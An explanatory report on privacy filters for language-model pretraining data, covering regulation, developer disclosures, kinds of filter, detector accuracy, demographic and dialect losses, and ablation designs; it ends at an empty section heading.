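# How privacy filters on pretraining data change what language models know and how they behave

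## What privacy filters remove from training text, and why

A privacy filter is a rule or program that removes personal data from a language model's training text. The personal data may be a phone number on a web page, a name in a court report or a forum user's account of an illness. Some filters replace the personal data and keep the rest of the page, while others drop the whole page or website. Developers use filters to protect the people who appear in the text, but a filter can also remove the facts, advice, arguments and ways of talking that surround the personal data. How much of this the model loses depends largely on how coarse the filter is.

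### How developers train and test a language model

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and the habits of many kinds of writing. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has no consistent style and no rules about what to refuse.

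Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers, have people rate its replies, and train it towards the replies that scored well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes pretraining and post-training similarly in its notice on model training. The privacy filters discussed here act before pretraining, so the information they remove can reach the model only through the much smaller post-training data or through documents and search results it receives during use.

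Researchers use ablations to measure what one part of the training text contributes. They train models with and without that part, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, used ablations when building a public corpus of three trillion tokens. Their test models each had 1.2 billion parameters, and they stopped training at 150 billion tokens because full runs would have cost too much. They warn that choices that seem right at this size may not suit larger models.

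Such comparisons use standard tests, three of which will come up often. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and measures academic and factual knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short everyday scene. Social IQa questions cover why someone in a small social situation acted as they did, how another person will feel, or what is likely to happen next. Soldaini and colleagues used eight tests, including HellaSwag but not MMLU or Social IQa.

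### Why developers remove personal data

Language models can memorise personal information in their training text. If the same email address appears in the footer of a thousand pages, a model lowers its training error by learning the address exactly, and a user who types the start of the footer may then get the address back. Soldaini and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced personal information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists memorisation among the risks of scraping in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It also warns that a model might infer new things about a person from data about that person and others.

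Developers also limit memorisation by deleting duplicates, so that a model sees the same string fewer times. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a further defence used in Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The training program skipped about 2% of the tokens (0.3 of 15 trillion) when it scored the model's predictions, so the model was never trained to predict every token in a passage. The researchers planted excerpts from old books in the training text up to 128 times, and the method still strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. But it would not obviously stop a model from learning a fact about someone that many pages state in different words.

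Data protection law gives developers another reason to filter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to scraping whenever the scraped text contains personal data, which includes names, contact details and any other information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. Posting in public does not count as consent to scraping, so private developers tend to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground on which they must show that they need the data and that their purpose does not override the interests of the people concerned. Filters help them show both. The GDPR is stricter about data that reveal health, ethnic origin, political opinion or sexual orientation, which are common in ordinary forum threads, and prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies.

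Finally, website owners themselves object, most of them in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may fetch what. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in five European national domains in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Often the owner had not made that choice, because shop platforms and hosting companies had written between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs by default, depending on the country. People who post on a forum usually have even less say over the file than the owner does, so it is an odd way to protect their privacy. A heading in *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), a dossier from the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes the methods for refusing scrapers as fallible and unsuited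 to personal data.

### What regulators have asked for

In 2025 and 2026, European regulators made limited requests of developers, which depend on what each developer is able to filter. They have not told developers to leave out forums and social networks as a category.

The CNIL settled its guidance in June 2025, after a consultation that drew 62 responses. Some respondents doubted that anyone had filters that worked before collection. In *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), the CNIL replied that developers who cannot filter out a category, such as sensitive data or data about minors, must exclude the types of site that contain it by nature. It also required developers to respect robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep automated visitors out. Avoiding a standing list of very intrusive sites by default remained a recommendation. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives health forums,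 pornographic sites and genealogical databases as examples of such sites. In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of the guidance, the CNIL holds that scraping is not prohibited in itself. It also worries that people who expect scrapers to collect whatever they write may start to censor themselves, a harm that filtering the finished corpus cannot undo.

The EDPB gave similar advice in draft guidelines, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened for comment until 30 October. The Board says developers should leave out sites and social networks with mainly underage users, as well as sites that use technical means to refuse scraping. They should also use pattern matching to catch items with a fixed format, such as phone and social security numbers. The Board suggests further safeguards that a developer may need to pass the legitimate-interest test, including skipping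 social network pages behind a login and replacing direct identifiers with placeholders. In one example, a developer collects twenty years of social media pages and discussion forums without direct identifiers. The Board addresses only whether the developer must notify each person individually, and concludes that it need not. It does not rule on the collection as a whole, but it treats the forums as a usable source and describes excluding pages that directly identify people as a suitable precaution.

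A developer who drops every forum on privacy grounds therefore goes beyond these texts. But the CNIL's rule does apply to a forum for patients or one full of teenagers if no finer filter works. By that logic, better detection of personal data would let developers keep more forum text.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish more about their filters than they used to, though rarely enough to reconstruct one. OpenAI (2025) says it first excludes sources with restricted access and sites that mainly aggregate personal data, then removes duplicates, and then uses its own tool to mask personal details in the remaining text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) again reports filtering to reduce personal information, and adds that the company's crawler respects robots.txt and does not enter password-protected pages. The summary lists "community and general-interest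 sites" among the most relevant sources the company crawled.

Anthropic makes the same commitments about robots.txt and passwords. It acknowledges that its training text incidentally contains names, contact information and biographical details, and it mentions deduplication and "randomizing certain sequences" as steps in preparing that text. In these documents, neither company names a forum or social network that it leaves out for privacy. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that both have also disclosed, under a California transparency law, that their training data may contain personal information.

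Outsiders can learn only so much from such statements. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission explains in its *General FAQ*. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab tracked down 80 of these summaries and found many vague or incomplete. Exact rules and percentages are available only from open projects such as Dolma and Apertus.

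### Five kinds of filter and one forum post

Filters differ most in the size of the piece they cut. An invented post, of the sort that fills family-advice forums, makes the differences visible:

> My sister Dana quit her job at a clinic in Leeds and Mum hasn't spoken to her since. Dana thinks she's furious. I think she's scared, because she keeps quoting Dickens at us about the workhouse. Has anyone else been stuck in the middle like this? Write to me at tomasz.r@example.com, I'd rather not do it all in public. Tomasz

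**Span masking** replaces an identifier with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the text. The version that needs the least computation uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings of a fixed shape. It changes the last request in the post to "Write to me at EMAIL" and leaves everything else, including names. Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma's web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They masked these identifiers on pages with five or fewer, which affected 0.02% of the web documents, and dropped pages with more, which removed 0.001%. The web collection came to 3.7 billion documents, so these shares would amount to roughly 750,000 and 37,000 pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did much the same for Apertus with email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers. They left mathematics and code alone because the patterns too often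 match harmless strings there.

A detector that uses context can also remove names. OpenAI has released a small model, Privacy Filter, that labels every token of a text and masks eight categories, including private persons, addresses, dates and account numbers. It is meant to keep information that is properly public, so in the post it should mask Dana, Tomasz and the email address but keep Dickens. OpenAI reports that the model finds 98% of the identifiers in a standard test set, but that it can miss uncommon ones and can mask too much or too little in short texts, such as most forum posts. Even if it masked everything it should, the post would still describe a woman who quit a clinic in Leeds and fell out with her mother. Her former colleagues might well recognise her, so the masked post may still be personal data under the GDPR's broad definition. OpenAI warns against treating the tool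 as an anonymiser.

**Anonymisation of all names** replaces the names of public people as well as private ones. The mother now "keeps quoting NAME at us about the workhouse". The text keeps the quarrel and the guess about why the mother is silent, but loses the link between Dickens and the workhouse. If everyone gets the same placeholder, a reader also has to work out from the grammar who is who. Neither Dolma nor Apertus replaces all names, so there is no figure from a production corpus to compare with the 0.02%. The share would have to be far higher, because almost all news reports and encyclopedia articles name someone.

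**Document removal** deletes a whole text because it contains an identifier. Dolma's rules depend on the source. On an ordinary web page, the invented post would lose only its email address. Soldaini and colleagues judged Reddit posts too short for masking to be worthwhile, so they removed any post in which they found an identifier. Under that rule, the email address would cause the whole post to be removed, including the details about the sister, the mother and the disagreement over whether she is angry or afraid.

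**Opt-out compliance** removes text based on the site's robots.txt file, regardless of what the post contains. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked websites by how much text they contribute to two large public web datasets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains. They checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 for rules against AI crawlers. If they found a block, they deleted all of that site's text back to 2013. They kept sites whose file they couldn't reach. So if the forum blocked AI crawlers in 2024, a post from 2014 is removed too. This step removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones, more than the small share of sites with such blocks in Lawenda's crawl would suggest. Blocks are far more common on the largest sites. Lawenda cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues that found restrictive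 rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most text in three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

**Source exclusion** leaves out the whole forum, including the post, its replies and unrelated threads, whether or not they contain personal data. Dolma included Reddit, and leaving it out would have removed 377 million of the 4.4 billion documents (about 9%) but only 89 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens (2.9%), because posts are short. Excluding all forums would remove more text, because a general web crawl also picks up pages from smaller ones.

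These shares come from different corpora, and some count documents while others count tokens, but the difference in scale is clear. Pattern-based masking removes a few words from each of a few documents in every ten thousand. Opt-outs and source exclusion remove whole percentage points of the training text, disproportionately from particular kinds of site.

### Other reasons for removing the same text

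Developers remove far more text for other reasons than to protect privacy. In Dolma's web pages, one set of quality rules marked 15% of the characters for removal, and another, which targets paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, marked 23%. Filters for hateful and sexual content removed another 5.5% to 7.3% at the lenient setting Soldaini and colleagues chose. Apertus's privacy step deletes no documents, while its toxicity step drops the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.

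The invented post is about 330 characters long, so Dolma's length rules would have removed it before the privacy rule applied. Soldaini and colleagues discarded Reddit comments under 500 characters and opening posts under 400. They also discarded comments with fewer than three votes and everything from about 26,000 banned or adult sections of the site. Rules like these may explain why personal conversation is missing from a corpus, so they are worth checking before attributing the gap to the privacy filter.

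A single rule can also serve both copyright and privacy. The EU's legal basis for opt-outs is a copyright provision that lets rightholders reserve their works from text and data mining "by machine-readable means". The CNIL and the EDPB have since made respecting the robots.txt files used for these opt-outs part of data protection. OpenAI, by contrast, blocks sites on a US government piracy list purely for copyright reasons and sites that aggregate personal data for privacy reasons, though from the outside both measures look like a list of blocked domains.

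Soldaini and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their quality, content and duplicate filters overlapped very little, so together they removed nearly as much text as the sum of what each removed alone. People can exclude the same website for different reasons, as with robots.txt, but filters that judge individual passages seem to pick out different passages.

### Three grades of evidence

Few researchers have published comparisons of models trained with and without a privacy filter. Much of the evidence on the effects of such filters comes from experiments done for other purposes, and these experiments are not equally reliable.

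Evidence is direct when the experiment tests a privacy filter. The Dolma paper, for example, compared masking with removal and found no difference in test scores. Even a direct result applies only to the filter tested, so a test of email masking is little evidence about the effects of excluding forums.

The next grade of evidence comes from experiments that removed the same source for a reason other than privacy. A researcher may leave out Reddit because of its licence terms, or a news site because of its robots.txt file. The reason for the removal does not affect training, so the results carry over well as long as the experiment removed roughly what the privacy filter would remove. Experiments that comply with opt-outs often fail this condition because they remove news publishers and shops along with forums, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to the forums.

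Proxy evidence comes from other kinds of filters, such as those for toxicity or quality, which remove text only partly similar to what a privacy filter removes. For example, researchers can study a toxicity filter that deletes heated personal exchanges to get an idea of what a model might lose if personal conversation in general were removed. They cannot measure the size of that loss this way, and given Dolma's finding about overlap, they should not assume that the two filters would delete the same posts.

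## Checking what a filter removes and whose writing is lost

Before training anything, a developer can read samples of the text a filter removes and the text it keeps. This audit takes far fewer resources than an ablation. It shows how much of the removed text was personal, how much personal data the filter missed, and which sites, kinds of writing and groups of people lost the most text. It can't show what a model would lose as a result, but a developer who knows which text is missing knows which abilities to test.

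### How to run an audit

An audit starts with a written definition of what the filter should catch, because definitions differ even among published test sets. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) defined 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel a public test set using those definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the marked items had only the old label. One was in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where the number was labeled a passport number although nothing else in the sentence suggests a passport. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed items, and their judgments matched the new labels about 70% of the time, so some of the old labels were probably right. A developer has to settle such cases, including whether a shop's phone number or the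 last four digits of a card qualify, before anyone can count errors.

The auditors then draw a random sample of what the filter flagged and check each item by hand. The share that is personal data is the filter's precision. With 200 items, the estimate has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good filter from a bad one. Each kind of identifier needs its own sample, because names are so common that a combined sample would contain few of the others.

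Identifiers that a filter misses are harder to count. To measure recall, the share of all identifiers that the filter finds, auditors have to search the text it left alone, where identifiers may be rare. At Dolma's masking rate of 0.02%, about two in 10,000 random web pages would contain anything to mask. Auditors can save time by running a second detector and reading the pages on which the two disagree, or by planting made-up identifiers in real text and counting how many the filter finds. Both methods can overestimate recall, since the first overlooks identifiers that both detectors miss and the second overlooks kinds that nobody thought to plant.

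Finally, the auditors work out a removal rate for each source, kind of text and group of writers. They need a copy of the corpus from before the filter ran, and they should count tokens as well as documents. C4, a widely used web corpus of 365 million English documents, was built with a blocklist that excludes any document containing a listed offensive word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and found that it had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were on average about three times as long as the others, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. A privacy filter that drops a document over a single identifier should also remove long documents more often than short ones.

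### How well detectors find personal data

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) compared regular expressions with Presidio as detectors of personal information in C4. Presidio is an open-source Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a named-entity recogniser, a model that uses context to label names of people, places and organisations. For each method, they checked 200 detections of each type of personal information. They did this themselves because hiring outside annotators would have exposed people's data again.

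| Identifier | Flagged by Presidio | Presidio's precision | Flagged by patterns | Patterns' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 9.1 million | 99% | 8.7 million | 74.5% |
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 22.3 million | 67.5% |
| International bank account number | 4,777 | 98.5% | 53,806 | 7.5% |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 26% | 1.4 million | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 344,771 | 0.5% |
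| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0% | 5.3 million | 0% |
| Personal name | 1.44 billion | 52% | not tested | not tested |

Both methods do well where the format is distinctive. Long numbers are harder because book numbers, patent numbers and part numbers look much like account numbers. Presidio does better on international bank account numbers because it uses a checksum, a calculation on the digits that most random strings fail. It does poorly on IP addresses because it often flagged a single colon as one.

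Precision here counts a match as correct only if its label is right, which makes some filters look more destructive than they are. The text that the email patterns flagged overlapped with real personal information 98% of the time, and many of the strings flagged as social security numbers were phone numbers. Masking that information would have been correct even with the wrong label. C4 may also still contain social security numbers, despite the 0% precision for that category. Finding none in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 80,000 of the 5.3 million strings that the patterns flagged.

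Names have the largest effect on how much text a filter changes. They made up 97% of everything Presidio flagged, and about half of those detections were wrong. Masking them all would have replaced some 690 million pieces of ordinary text, or about two per document.

Subramani and colleagues also read the 100 documents with the most detections (999 to 6,888 each). Thirty-one were dumps of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names, and eight were US voter records with home addresses. More than half contained extensive sensitive data, and the rest were lists of items such as book and product numbers. This supports Dolma's rule of dropping pages with many identifiers and masking the identifiers on other pages, since a model would learn little from a phone list.

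Subramani and colleagues could not measure misses, because nobody had marked every identifier in C4. Newer tests use text with known identifiers, and Presidio's recall varies enormously among them:

- On sample résumés, in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), Presidio caught everything. Regular expressions caught 88.9% of identifiers but missed every name that the researchers had not listed in advance.
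- On maths tutoring sessions, in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), it found 75% to 78%. But about three quarters of what it flagged was wrong, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had good reason to leave mathematics out of Apertus's masking step.
- On *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten test sets and accepts only exact boundaries and labels, it found 13%.
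- On the most sensitive items in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, it found 7%. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%.

A filter's recall figure means little unless readers know what text it was measured on. Web pages are more varied than résumés, and people on forums often disguise their contact details, for example by writing "at" instead of "@" in an email address. In *REDACT*, Presidio caught only 7% of such disguised mentions and 2% of partial ones.

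OpenAI's Privacy Filter also did worse in outside tests than in OpenAI's own, where its recall was 98%. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 63% recall and 62% precision on 100 synthetic examples that came with the model. Dates caused the most false alarms, and non-English addresses caused the most misses. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) covers tools for race-blind charging, in which prosecutors first read a case without signs of the suspect's race. There, Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases. Counting whole cases makes any detector look worse, because one that finds 95% of names would still miss at least one in 64% of documents with 20 names each. But a detector with 98% recall would miss a name in that many cases only if a typical case contained over 50 names.

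The researchers used the same audit to improve their own redaction tool. Its first version let race-related information through in 30% of cases, partly because it didn't recognise abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. They then revised the tool's instructions to cover those abbreviations.

Hsu and Berlin also warn that detectors that score well on test sets can still flag a lot of harmless text. They therefore tuned each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations to keep false alarms low before comparing recall. The equivalent for a pretraining filter would be to tune it on a random sample of the corpus.

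Computing time is a weaker reason than it used to be for relying on patterns alone. The fastest tool in *Redacting Personal Data* that caught every identifier took a median of 13.5 milliseconds per text. At that speed, Dolma's 3.7 billion web pages would take about 580 days on one processor, or 14 hours on a thousand. Longer pages would take more time, and using a large language model instead would take far more.

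### Where identifiers concentrate

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, searched for names, phone numbers, postal addresses and email addresses in C4 and in the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources, from medical papers to film subtitles. In the Pile, books contain the most identifiers. They are also the longest documents, and they score highly on a classifier that looks for text resembling Wikipedia and books. Many of the names in them must belong to characters, authors and historical figures, and a basic name detector cannot tell these from private people.

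C4 shows a similar split. Documents that the classifier rated as high quality had 1.6 to 1.8 times as many names, but fewer email addresses, postal addresses and phone numbers. A filter for contact details therefore mostly affects lower-rated pages, while a filter for names affects edited prose and the facts it gives about the people named.

When a filter removes whole documents, longer ones are more likely to be lost. Suppose every 1,000 words have a 10% chance of containing an identifier. The filter would then have about a 5% chance of removing a 500-word page, but would almost certainly remove an 80,000-word book. Anyone filtering books this way should at least split them into chapters or pages first.

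Longpre and colleagues also provide a rough check on using toxicity filters as a proxy for privacy filters. In the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to contain identifiers, so the two filters would remove some of the same text. In C4, toxic documents were no more likely to contain identifiers. The difference may come from books, which score high for both toxicity and identifiers and are mostly absent from C4, a web crawl.

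### Whose English a word blocklist removes

The best-known audit by dialect is by Dodge and colleagues, who compared C4 with and without the blocklist. They gave each document the most probable of four labels: African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or other. The probabilities came from a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the African American English documents, 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, 6.2% of the White-aligned ones and 7.2% of the rest.

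If a corpus had 1,000 African American English documents and 100,000 White-aligned ones, the blocklist would leave 580 and 93,800. The ratio would fall from 1.00% to 0.62%, so a model's training data would contain about 38% less African American English relative to White-aligned English.

Much of the removed text was harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. Documents mentioning a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of these and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

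Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the dialect count on 12 public corpora, calling the dialect African American Language. Their totals for C4 with and without the blocklist imply a removal rate of 37%, close to the earlier 42%. The blocklist explains only part of the scarcity, since even without it only about one C4 document in 900 was labeled African American Language. The share was 0.12% in Dolma and 0.007% in RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, it was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

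To check what these documents contain, Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of them from C4. The dialect model was unreliable, and it did worst where it was most confident. Among texts it gave a probability of at least 90%, the readers found features of African American Language in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

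The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts that did have such features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the C4 documents that the model labelled as African American Language shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics, which are part of the culture but don't represent everyday speech well. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, though they rarely agreed on which ones.

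Some of the removed text was spam, imitation and lyrics, so the 42% removal rate doesn't measure how much authentic African American writing was lost. Lyrics alone don't explain the loss. Their share was nearly 15% without the blocklist, and applying the two shares to the document totals implies that the blocklist removed about half of the documents with lyrics and about 35% of the others. The blocklist also changed the grammar of the remaining text. Sentences without a form of "be", such as "he running", were the most common feature in C4 before the blocklist and much rarer after it.

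Newer filters use trained classifiers instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters, for language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of web documents labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, and 13 were also more likely to remove the African American texts. Those texts were chosen because the dialect model gave them at least an 80% probability of being African American Language, but in C4 the readers had confirmed fewer than a third of the texts that met this threshold. The result may therefore partly reflect how filters treat mislabelled texts, such as lists of rappers' names.

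In a second test, Deas and colleagues used texts of known origin. Most filters scored conversation transcripts higher than tweets, and tweets higher than lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, so a filter that favours them has few to keep.

### Losses by topic, region and gender

Auditors can use what people say about themselves instead of guessing at dialect. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and took another random page from each site. They then ran ten filters on those random pages, six for quality and four for identifying English text.

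The quality filters often selected by topic. One set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% of those from legal sites. Classifiers that score pages by their resemblance to a reference collection favoured the topics that collection covered. When Lucy and colleagues used one of these classifiers to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, they removed a third of those by home inspectors.

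The English filters removed pages from some regions more often than others. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages did mix languages, but names of people, products and places also caused the filters to misclassify English text as foreign.

Nearly all the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, even within the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to prefer the polished writing of organisations. The simple rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. A privacy filter could easily reverse this, since personal sites are more likely to give someone's name, contact details and life story.

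Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people mentioned on web pages, who may not have written those pages. They matched names in samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to entries in the database Wikidata, then measured how often seven filters removed mentions of men and women of Western and "post-colonial" origin. Their post-colonial category includes minorities such as African Americans.

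The five filters for harmful content removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, with one near tie. C4's blocklist, for instance, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The two quality filters removed much larger shares, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. One removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men. These figures cover only people who have a Wikidata entry and whose names a recogniser found. Western men account for two thirds of the mentions.

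### Do privacy filters cause the same losses?

The filters in these audits target offensive words, low quality or languages other than English, so the results are only indirect evidence about privacy filters. There is no obvious reason why a pattern that matches email addresses would remove more text in one dialect than in another. A privacy filter could more plausibly affect groups unequally by excluding social media or through errors in detecting names.

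People write in informal dialect mostly on social media, which is why researchers built the dialect model from tweets. Excluding social networks should therefore remove a disproportionate amount of dialect, but the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined give only weak evidence on this. Documents labelled as African American Language make up 0.12% of both Dolma, which includes Reddit, and RefinedWeb, which comes entirely from a general web crawl. However, the two corpora also differ in their other filters, and Reddit's users may write differently from Twitter's. A developer who plans to drop a particular site should measure the dialects on that site rather than assume that all social media are alike.

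*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested name detection directly in Presidio and two commercial tools by inserting thousands of names into 32 sentences from real customer-service chats. Each first name belonged mostly to people of one ethnic group. One comparison used Asian and White names that were about equally common in the US population, and another used the names of children born in New York. The table gives the share of names each tool missed.

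| Names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander, equally common | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| White, equally common | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Black, New York births | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| White, New York births | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |

The gaps depend heavily on the tool. Presidio's miss rates for equally common Asian and White names showed no statistically significant difference, while Google's tool missed the Asian names almost three times as often as the White names. Full names are easier to detect. Overall, the three tools missed 7% to 13% of the full names of members of the US Congress.

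Other studies found similar gaps. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), a study of medical records, found that services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all detected White and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. On average, the tools it tested detected even uncommon White names more often than fairly common Asian names. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) reports the same advantage for White names in general-purpose recognisers and attributes it partly to training data with more White names. Language models may not fully solve the problem because names can be ambiguous, as *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) points out. For example, some first names are also ordinary words.

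These errors have the opposite effect to the blocklist. If 100 pages each mentioned one Asian first name and another 100 each mentioned one White first name, a document-removal filter with the error rates of Google's tool would keep 51 of the first group and 19 of the second. A model could memorise the names left in the corpus, so people with Asian first names would get less privacy, but the filter would remove less writing about them.

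A filter would remove more of a group's writing if it wrongly flagged their ordinary words as names. Mansfield and colleagues found no such false alarms, but they used sentences from customer-service chats and did not test dialect. Unusual spelling, slang and nicknames might well cause false alarms. Before relying on a name recogniser, a developer could run it on transcripts or posts in the relevant dialect and compare the number of false alarms per thousand words with the number for standard English.

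### Does the lost text make models worse at dialect?

Dodge and colleagues write that C4's blocklist directly causes models to understand some dialects less well, because the models are trained on less of them. This seems obvious, but they did not train any models to test it. Deas and colleagues also studied the corpora, not models trained on them, and Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on models to future work. Longpre and colleagues trained models with and without the blocklist, but tested them on question answering and toxicity, not on dialect.

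The effect could be smaller than the removal rates suggest, since so much of the lost text was imitation, lyrics or spam. It could also be larger for particular skills, because a model has little text to learn from when a dialect makes up only a thousandth of the corpus, even before filtering. An ablation could settle this by training matched models with and without the filter, then comparing how well they predict conversation transcripts in African American Language and in standard English. If the filter does harm, the filtered model should fall further behind the unfiltered one on the African American Language transcripts than on the standard English ones.

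Understanding a dialect and writing in it are also different goals. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. They also warn that collecting more text from a community without its consent can increase the privacy risks to its members. Before scraping more social media, a developer who wants to restore lost dialect text could therefore look for transcripts whose speakers agreed to their use.

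## Designing an experiment that isolates a filter's effect

An audit shows which text a filter removes, but measuring how the removal affects a model requires comparing models. Researchers do this in four ways. They train a model from scratch without the text, add the text back near the end of training, make a finished model forget it, or train many small models on different mixtures and fit a statistical model to the results. Dolma used the first method to compare masking and removal in an actual privacy filter. Most other examples concern opt-outs, code or kinds of web page, but developers can use the same methods to test a privacy filter.

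### Training from scratch without the text

This design is an ordinary ablation in which the filter is the only difference. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study robots.txt opt-outs. The paper compares two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and the other on 100 billion tokens from a version without the sites that block AI crawlers.

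The method takes a lot of computing because every filter needs its own training run. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) report in *Organize the Web* that training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens took 183 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so each of Fan and colleagues' models would have needed about 660 hours at the same efficiency.

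For some sources, models trained with and without the data are already public. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) released models trained on 25 corpora, including a later version of Dolma with and without Reddit. The models come in 14 sizes of up to a billion parameters, so a developer can run new tests on them to learn what Reddit contributes.

Excluding a website also doesn't remove every copy of its text. In Fan and colleagues' corpus, the share of documents with a long passage matching the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished its articles. Forum posts can survive in the same way, and the experiment then understates what they contribute.

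### Adding the text back late in training

A design that needs less compute starts with one model trained on filtered text. Shortly before training ends, the developer makes two copies of it. One copy continues training on filtered text, and the other trains on filtered text plus the text that the filter removed. During this last stage, called the cooldown, the training program gradually reduces the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters.

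Fan and colleagues trained one model on 90 billion tokens, then copied it and trained each copy on 10 billion more. Testing five sources this way takes six copies (one per source and one with no added source) and 150 billion tokens in total. Training six models from scratch would take 600 billion.

The saving has a drawback, because the experiment measures what the text adds at the end of training, when the model has already learned most of what it knows. A model trained on forums from the start might have learned something different from them. Fan and colleagues tried both designs on 1,000 questions about *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the blocked sites throughout got 28.9% right, the one never trained on them got 27.5%, and the one trained on them only in the cooldown got 26.9%. With 1,000 questions, differences this small could be due to chance, so they don't show whether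 the designs agree.

The share of added text matters too. Fan and colleagues added each source in its natural proportion, which is realistic but makes the effects of small sources hard to detect. The ablations in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took half of the training text from the source under test and half from an established mixture. This makes an effect easier to see, but a forum would never make up half of a real corpus, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much a filter would harm a model.

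### Making a finished model forget a source

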